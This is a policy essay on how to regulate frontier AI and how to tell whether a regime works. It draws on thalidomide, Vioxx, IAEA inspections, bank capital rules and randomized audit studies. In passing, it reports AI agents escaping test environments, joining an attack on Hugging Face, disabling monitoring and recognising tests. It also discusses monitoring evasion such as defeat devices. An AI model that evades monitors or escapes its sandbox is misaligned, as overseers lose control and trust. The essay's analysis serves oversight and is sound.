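The best evidence for the law comes from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better safety data. The United States had 17 known cases, some from samples the company had already given to doctors. This comparison between countries is unusually clear, but it depends on one drug and one persistent official.

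A later review also supports the 1962 requirement. Experts examined some 3,400 products introduced when the law required evidence only of safety, and found about 1,050 ineffective. But Sam Peltzman, the economist who doubted the benefits of the car standards, argued in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists attributed part of the decline to a shortage of new discoveries, because fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

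Approval trials can miss a harm that is slow to appear or looks like ordinary illness. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The next year, a large study found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with a placebo. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then.

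A doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra event every seven years (20 patients × 0.0072 extra events per patient per year ≈ 0.14 a year), and would probably have blamed it on the patient's age or blood pressure. Researchers could detect the harm only by comparing thousands of patients. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues used the records of a large health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

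The FDA received the naproxen study in June 2000, but the label did not include its findings until April 2002. The agency had to negotiate the wording with Merck because it could not order such changes until 2007.

### Nuclear energy

The nuclear regime that people most often propose as a model for AI is meant to stop the spread of weapons, not to prevent reactor accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to bombs. Most countries have accepted these checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

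The inspectors work much like accountants. A country declares the nuclear material at each site, and the inspectors weigh it, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. They then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If inspectors find only 81, then 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, though, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely heavily on seals and cameras.

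In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to inspection, because military alliances, diplomatic pressure and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

There is better evidence that inspectors can detect cheating. In 1992, their samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But detection did not stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

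Iraq, by contrast, had passed its IAEA inspections before the Gulf War of 1991. After its defeat, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly. The earlier inspections had covered declared material in declared buildings, and Iraq had kept most of the weapons programme elsewhere.

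The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access. Countries that accept it also declare related research, uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other locations at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take dust samples to check for traces of secret work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

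### Banking

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear the first losses. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, set the minimum at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. From 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to estimate some of the risks from trading, and a 2004 agreement let them do the same for loans.

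The choice of model greatly affects how much capital a bank needs. Under the 1988 rules, ordinary mortgages had a risk weight of 50 per cent, so a bank with £100 billion of them needed £4 billion of capital (100 × 0.5 × 0.08). If the bank's own model reduced the weight to 15 per cent, it needed only £1.2 billion, and a loss of 2 per cent on the same mortgages would wipe that out.

The 1988 rules led banks to hold more capital. The average capital ratio of large banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. This is evidence that banks complied, but there is better evidence about outcomes for deposit insurance, which promises customers their savings if the bank fails. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The United States introduced deposit insurance in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year, although many of the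 weakest had already closed.

In June 2007, the British mortgage bank Northern Rock received permission to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The models showed that it had more than enough, so in July it announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend. By September it could no longer borrow enough money to keep operating, a danger the capital rules hardly covered, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. A year later, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within days of reporting a capital ratio of about 11 per cent, well above the minimum.

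The crisis alone does not prove that banks had used the models to understate risk, but a study by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig gives stronger evidence. They compared loans by German banks that had moved to their own models with loans still under the standard rules. The models gave lower estimates of default, but more of those borrowers defaulted. The banks also charged those borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk.

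The Basel Committee still lets banks use their own risk models but limits the models' effect. Banks must now have capital of at least 3 per cent of their total exposure, whatever level of risk their models estimate. Under a later rule, which countries are still introducing, a bank's modelled risk total cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure the standard method gives. An AI regulator could similarly require some safeguards for every frontier model, including those that pass their developer's own tests.

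### Which features carry over to AI

The four regimes had some of the following advantages, but none had them all.

| Feature | Aviation | Medicines | Nuclear inspection | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Yes, for decades | Yes, same molecule and dose | Yes, the physics does not change | No, banks change products and positions daily | No, developers keep changing models |
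| Countable inputs | Aircraft, parts and flights | Doses and patients | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Money, but not risk | Chips and computation, but not capability |
| Known failure modes | Many, from a century of accidents | Many, but some appear late | Diversion and secret plants | Many, but crises take new forms | Few, and the list is changing |
| Independent data | Flight recorders and investigators | Hospital and insurance records | Inspectors' own measurements | Supervisors' examinations, but banks' own models | Little, since developers control most of it |
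| Few actors | Two main makers of large airliners | Many companies | Few countries with sensitive plants | About 30 banks of global importance, thousands of others | Few leading developers, but many users of open-weight models |
| Power to stop | Regulators can ground aircraft | Regulators can refuse or withdraw approval | Weak against a determined state | Supervisors can close a bank | New in the EU and untested; only proposed in California |

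Governments can build some of these features. A legislature can give a regulator the power to stop a model, as Congress gave the FDA more power after Vioxx. It can also create independent data by requiring developers to keep records and let outsiders examine them. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but other developers did not hear of it, much as TWA's pilots did not hear of United's near miss. A reporting system could have passed on that warning without any advance in AI science.

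People learn how a technology fails by collecting and studying incidents, which takes time. AI models change faster than aircraft did, so there is less time to do this.

Whether a design stays stable depends mostly on the technology. A regulator could require a company to freeze a model between approval and release, but if it made the company stop improving its models, much of their value would be lost. The number of actors depends partly on policy, at least until a developer releases an open-weight model.

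Counting physical inputs, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, would only partly work for AI. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium. If a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, its operator has 3 million chip-days of computing to account for. An inspector who could trace only 2.4 million of them to declared work would ask about the other 600,000. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. If the computation needed halved every year, a computing threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to catch models of the same ability.

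Finished models are even harder to count. Taking plutonium from a store reduces the amount left, but copying a model leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. An inspector who checked only declared systems would miss secret copies, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme, and a copied model leaves no radioactive dust for inspectors to detect.

### The Finland–Norway proposal

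On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The paper asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

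Støre compared the proposed international body to oversee AI development to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a similar agency within the UN but would accept another arrangement if the UN's name put people off, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

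The initiative began with 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By 22 October, 30 countries and the European Commission supported it (Sabah, *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı*, 2026). Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October, after which experts were to discuss possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul, *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). But the agency does not exist yet. The text is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing system (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

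The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five weapon states recognised by the treaty accept only limited, voluntary checks. An AI agency would have a harder job in this respect, because it would have to inspect the leading countries themselves, chiefly the United States and China. Neither country's leader has signed the call, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

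Enforcement would be difficult too. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council could not force either country to comply. DCNews reports that Stubb told Politico guardrails would be in both countries' interest. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such cooperation when they both supported the IAEA during the Cold War. According to Uuk, the EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make a global agreement more likely.

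If governments create an agency, they could learn from Iraq and give the agency the power to look for undeclared work from the start. The IAEA's members did not agree on the Additional Protocol until six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme, and 40 years after the IAEA was founded.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body in a Bloomberg interview in September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the banking crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The board monitors the financial system, recommends rules and reviews whether its members have adopted them, but it is not based on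 a treaty and cannot inspect or close a bank.

This model can be set up quickly. The G20 agreed to expand an existing forum in November 2008 and had the new board in place by April 2009, whereas the IAEA started work more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech. Canada may also find it easier to persuade the United States to join a board that cannot overrule US decisions.

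But the Financial Stability Board can be effective because its members return home to agencies that already supervise banks. Few governments have an equivalent agency for frontier AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the new board would also evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board does nothing like this for banks. To test models, the new board would need its own laboratory staff and a legal right of access. Otherwise it would rely on companies' results, as the Basel Committee relied on banks' own risk models before 2008.

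Uuk reports that Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts about the plan in September, and that an open letter in November asked EU leaders to support it. On 3 December, Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". He did not directly answer when asked whether the board was certain to exist, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

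### The Paris Call and other plans

The Paris Call has more support from companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as its first signatories on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on that list. The signatories promise to develop a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also accept the principle of independent evaluation.

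Standard formats would make it easier to compare companies. The promise to follow national standards has less effect where a country has none, and the United States, whose government could do most to regulate OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

French president Emmanuel Macron suggested a remedy at a summit in Barbados later that month. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government had signed by then, and that Macron argued companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market. Aviation works similarly, because an airline cannot fly passengers into a country that refuses to accept its aircraft. Such a condition could restrain AI sales, but it would not cover a model that a company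 used only internally.

At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk that includes independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

At the Finland–Norway meeting in October, Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, suggested that countries recognise each other's safety evaluations, Sabah reports. This would save work and help countries that cannot test models themselves, but one country's mistake could spread to others. Many aviation authorities, for example, had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and after the crashes European regulators insisted on doing more of their own review.

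The other idea came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who proposed that interested countries begin with a trial system for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as aviation does. This is probably the easiest idea to adapt from an existing regime, because it would not need a stable design, a capability threshold or a reliable safety test. It would need reports from the developers whose agents caused the known incidents of 2026, and a recipient that companies trusted, which for American pilots meant NASA and not the FAA. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Paris Call, which describes progress on incident reporting as urgent but names no recipient for the reports.

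## How can anyone tell whether a regulatory regime works?

If governments create a body to regulate very powerful AI, they will eventually want to know whether it has reduced harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that body, which researchers call the counterfactual. They have to estimate it from another place, another period or another group of companies, and the estimate is only as good as that comparison.

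### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing injury rates can easily mislead people about whether workplace safety inspections work. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, even though the inspections did not cause them. Injury rates also usually fall again after a sharp rise, so a workplace inspected at its worst moment will probably improve whatever the inspectors do.

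Enforcement can also change the injury records, as Levine (2012) told a US House subcommittee in his testimony, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled, because they were recording more of their injuries. A rise in incident reports under SB 53 would be just as hard to interpret.

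Voluntary schemes raise a different problem, because their members may have been safer before they joined. Members of one OSHA programme had injury rates far below their industry average, but Levine points out that a below-average rate was a condition of joining. Likewise, the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice may already have been more careful than those that refused.

### Ways to estimate the missing outcome

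The most reliable method is to choose at random who gets the rule or the inspection, as in a drug trial. With enough participants, the two groups will otherwise be alike on average.

Where there is no lottery, researchers can use staggered adoption, comparing places that introduce a rule at different times. Suppose break-ins fall from 20 to 12 a year in a state that adopts a law, and from 18 to 15 in a state that has not yet adopted it. Researchers use the second state's fall of 3 to estimate what would have happened in the first state without the law, so the law's estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 fewer break-ins a year. This estimate is valid only if break-ins would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states. The study of data-breach laws and identity theft used this method.

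Researchers can compare countries in a similar way, but countries differ in more respects than neighbouring states do. They can also use a cutoff within one country. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used an OSHA plan that targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a set figure. Workplaces just above and just below the figure were nearly alike, but those above it were much more likely to be inspected.

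When there is only one case, researchers can list the steps by which the rule should have prevented harm and look for evidence of each. The thalidomide case is convincing partly because there were few steps between the FDA's refusal to approve the drug and the small number of American babies harmed.

### Gujarat: who pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit an audit each year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, as Anthropic did with Accenture. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of another arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The test covered all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. A lottery put 233 of them under the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

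Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The new system also had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

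Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system. The table compares the two sets of particle readings from those factories' boilers.

| Reading, old system | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

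About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at the factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. A regulator who counted only compliant readings would have missed most of the benefit, because it came from factories that polluted less but still exceeded the limit.

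The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They also could not separate the effects of the new system's four parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system was offered it at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison to confirm this.

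Assigning auditors to companies may not be enough to keep them independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities whose air-monitoring stations are run by outside firms that the cities did not choose. Some cities later gave their assigned firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed those contracts. This is a reason to also restrict an AI auditor's other business with the developer.

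Honest audits also need a regulator who acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories. An AI regulator without comparable powers should not expect the same response from developers.

### California: do inspections prevent injuries?

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In a *Science* paper, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 single-site firms that the agency selected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that it did not select. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection does not change a firm's incentive to record those claims.

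Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their claims cost 26 per cent less. The researchers found no sign of damage to the businesses. The 95 per cent confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent, which makes large job losses unlikely. The interval for sales was wider, from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, so a substantial fall in sales remains possible.

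Levine described this study to Congress as a randomised trial, the "gold standard". The US Department of Labor's review of the paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes it as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The inspection agency had used a lottery, but the researchers did not have the list of firms that had entered it, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The department's objection seems right, and a regulator can avoid the problem by keeping the list.

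Federal inspectors kept usable records of a later inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study of 13,251 dangerous workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Over about four years, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to require time off work than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

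Even when inspections are assigned by lottery, the estimated effect can depend on how researchers analyse the data. For the same programme, Arnold Ventures reports 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection, while *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports 2.4 fewer, or 9 per cent, over five years. The second figure covers a longer period, and the two analyses probably also differ in how they treat workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected anyway, as 24 per cent were within three years.

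These studies measure the effect of an inspector's visit, not of the whole regime. They leave out firms that took more care because an inspector might come, and firms that ignored the rules and were never inspected. Medical Xpress (2012) reports on a RAND study of California's rule requiring every employer to have an injury prevention programme. Injuries fell by about 20 per cent at workplaces that inspectors cited for breaking certain requirements of the rule, but RAND found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate fell after the rule began. Many employers had either not heard of the requirements or not been persuaded to follow them.

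### Air pollution on the days nobody measures it

American counties must keep the concentration of small particles in their air below federal limits. To save money, many monitoring sites measure it only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the other five days as well.

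Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 sites that were monitored only on some days was 1.6 per cent higher on the unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit, which is when the county had most reason to worry about a bad reading.

The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it did not appear around sites that measured every day. It also disappeared around six-day sites when they closed, although the EPA's calendar still listed the same dates. Local governments explain part of the gap, since they were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings on monitored days, for example asking people to drive less. A study of the limits that used only the official readings would therefore make the air look cleaner than it was.

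More frequent checks seem to help. Around sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days of less than 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring daily costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Good monitoring can also improve enforcement. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China introduced real-time air monitors, officials took more action against local firms and total pollution fell.

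Missing readings can also suggest that someone is evading monitoring. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors appeared to shut down strategically when pollution was likely to be high. Gaps in an AI developer's logs might be just as informative.

### Volkswagen: passing the test and failing on the road

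Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion with software called a defeat device. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States had the software. They passed laboratory tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired them to put portable equipment on three diesel cars and drive set routes in California (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20 (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The project received only about $69,000 (conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

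The EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the law in September 2015, 16 months after the engineers' report and about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale. A week later, the agency announced that it would screen cars for such software.

In *The impact of car pollution on infant and child health*, Alexander and Schwandt (2022) used the spread of the cheating cars across the United States as a natural experiment. They estimate that a 10 per cent increase in exhaust from these cars raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9 per cent and of acute asthma attacks among children by 8.0 per cent. This is indirect evidence that emission limits protect health when cars meet them.

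### Experiments that AI regulators could run

#### Random assignment of auditors

If California's legislature lets the state assign AI auditors to developers, the state could make the assignments at random and test the Gujarat system. A second team would repeat a sample of each auditor's checks. The state would then compare how often the second team disagreed with auditors paid by developers and with auditors paid from a central fund.

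There are too few leading developers to test a new regulatory system by randomly assigning whole companies to it. If six took part and three entered the new system, those three would come out as the best three by luck one time in 20 even if the system had no effect, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The regulator could randomly assign individual safety claims instead. If ten developers each made 40 checkable claims a year, it could send 200 of the 400 claims to auditors under each system.

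But a developer that does not know which claims will get the stricter audit may take more care with all of them. That would be good for safety but would hide the stricter audit's effect from the researchers. The experiment would also mainly measure whether developers' claims were true, so to learn about harm, the regulator would need to count something like agents' escapes from test environments, as Duflo and colleagues measured pollution as well as false reports.

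#### Unannounced checks

A regulator could randomly choose which safeguards to check on an agreed date and which to check without warning. If the announced checks went much better, the developer was probably preparing for them. Surprise checks would not stop models from recognising tests, so inspectors could also examine selected records of ordinary use from the previous month, much as the engineers drove Volkswagens on ordinary roads. The records would have to be complete, and somebody other than the developer should hold a copy, because OpenAI has reported that its own agents could disable monitoring.

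To test a safeguard that a law might require, developers could also apply it to a random half of their agents' runs. They already run enough agents for this. But if agents exchanged messages, as they did before the breach of Hugging Face, an agent without the safeguard could help one that had it and spoil the comparison. The developer would have to isolate the runs from each other as well as from the internet.

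#### Laws that start on different dates

California's law took effect a year before those of New York and Illinois, but the staggered start dates did not really leave New York without the rule in 2026. A developer that writes a safety framework for California uses the same framework, and usually the same models, in New York.

Differences in what state laws require may be more useful. Illinois will require independent audits in 2027 and California does not, but a developer that improves its security after an Illinois audit improves it everywhere. So researchers would have to compare developers that Illinois covers with those it does not, which are likely to be smaller or foreign. Hardly any frontier developers are close to the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, so it offers little basis for a comparison like Li and Singleton's.

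A legislature could create a better comparison by phasing in a new duty, with a lottery to decide which developers' models must comply in January and which in July. Regulators should also start counting incidents before the duty begins, preferably using sources the law does not affect, such as insurance claims or reports from companies that AI agents attack.

#### Comparisons across borders

Comparing countries would require a model or safeguard that was available in one country but not another, and a harm that stayed in the country where the model was used. Fraud against local consumers might qualify, but cyberattacks would not, because someone using a model in one country can attack a hospital in another. Researchers could check whether misuse fell during the 19-day interruption of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but the result would be hard to interpret because users could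 have switched to a rival's model and criminals could have waited for access to return.

#### Tracing a single case

Tracing needs no comparison group, so it suits an industry with few companies. To show that a rule prevented a break-in, investigators would look for a warning staff raised because of the rule, a decision to stop or change the work, and an attack that failed as a result.

There is public evidence of a warning and of OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work on Astra, but none that the pause prevented an attack. Investigators could test OpenAI's newer safeguards by replaying the July agents' actions against them in a sealed copy of the system. If the safeguards blocked the attack, that would be good evidence that they work against that method. Investigators would also need the company's internal messages and decisions to tell whether a law had caused OpenAI to adopt the safeguards.

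### Too many changes at once

Between August and November 2026, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI tightened its controls, METR's staff started work inside Anthropic, California sued OpenAI, and developers released more capable models. If incidents fall in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which of these changes caused the drop. To separate the effects of five changes, including how they might strengthen or weaken each other, researchers would need to observe all 32 (2⁵) combinations, each in a different group of developers, and there are fewer than 32 leading developers.

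Regulators can reduce this problem by introducing duties one at a time, but delaying a useful safeguard for research prolongs the risk it would reduce. Lotteries are easiest to justify when regulators can't cover every case. An office with staff to examine only 20 of 60 models must leave out 40 whatever method it uses, so it loses little by choosing the 20 at random. It could still examine any model that seemed urgently dangerous, provided it kept those cases out of the comparison.

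Results may also go out of date. The Gujarat experiment took two years, and developers would probably replace every model in an AI study of that length before it ended. But a finding about who should pay auditors would probably still apply, because it depends on how people respond to money.

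## How much can a short record prove about rare disasters?

The studies of auditors and inspections worked because false readings and workplace injuries are common. Frontier AI laws mainly aim to prevent disasters that may be decades apart, so researchers will have few or none to count. Three years without an AI disaster in California would be very weak evidence that SB 53 works, though the law's supporters may take it as proof.

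### A record without disasters

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The probability of n years in a row without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject is the 95 per cent upper limit:

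(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper limit on the yearly probability | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After three years without a disaster, the probability of one each year could still be above 50%. Showing that the yearly probability is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The true probability may be far below the upper limit, but the record alone can't show that.

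A clean record is also almost no help in telling a good rule from a useless one. Suppose a rule halves the yearly probability of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would be a great success. The rule would raise the chance of a decade without a disaster from 82 per cent to 90 per cent, so people would probably see ten quiet years with or without it.

A company cannot avoid the problem by counting its agents' runs instead of years. If its agents make a million runs in a year without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is about three per million runs. At that limit, there could still be an average of up to three disasters a year, or up to 30 if the company makes ten million runs the next year.

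A single disaster within three years would also be hard to interpret. Even if the yearly probability were only 1.7 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of at least one disaster in that time. Critics would call the regime a failure, but it might have been good and unlucky. Investigators would learn more from the cause of the disaster than from the number of disasters.

### How much depends on prior beliefs

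People usually have some opinion about a risk before they see any record. A Bayesian calculation starts from that opinion, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. In a common version, the prior works like an imaginary earlier record of *m* years with *a* disasters. After *n* real years without a disaster, the estimated yearly probability is *a*/(*m* + *n*).

The table applies this to three hypothetical people, who each start as if they had already seen one disaster. The pessimist's prior treats every yearly probability of disaster from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which is equivalent to having seen one disaster in two years.

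| Person | Prior | Estimate before the record | After 3 clean years | After 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1 disaster in 2 years | 50% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Moderate | 1 in 100 years | 1% | 0.97% | 0.91% |
| Optimist | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.0997% | 0.099% |

Ten years without a disaster considerably lower the pessimist's estimate of the risk but barely change the other two estimates. The pessimist's estimate is still 84 times the optimist's, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether the regime was safe enough.

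Frontier AI has no long safety record on which to base a prior, so conclusions about its safety depend more on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important even for ordinary software, because people can rarely be certain that a claim about its safety is true (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). A regulator can at least ask experts to state their priors, so that others can see how much of a conclusion comes from the record.

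### Common incidents are hard to read too

Less serious incidents, such as agents escaping from test environments, happen more often than disasters, so a change in their number should show up sooner. But when there are only a few, their number can also rise or fall by chance.

Suppose there are 10 incidents in the year before a rule takes effect and 5 in the year after. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either year, as if someone had tossed a coin for each. The chance of five or fewer heads in 15 tosses is about 15 per cent, so a fall from 10 to 5 is weak evidence that the rule helped. The number would have to fall from 10 to 3 before that chance dropped below 5 per cent. The same proportional fall is much more convincing with larger numbers, since luck alone would produce a fall from 100 to 50 less than once in 10,000 times.

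The coin calculation assumes incidents happen independently. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator could count that as one incident or 700. If agents copy each other, yearly totals will vary more than coin tosses would, so even a large fall may be luck. The number of runs also matters, because if developers ran twice as many agents and the number of incidents stayed at 10, the rate per run would have halved.

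### What software and self-driving cars taught engineers

Engineers met the same problem when computers took over critical work in aircraft. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not an unreasonable demand. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the 3/n rule implies that testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. This would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

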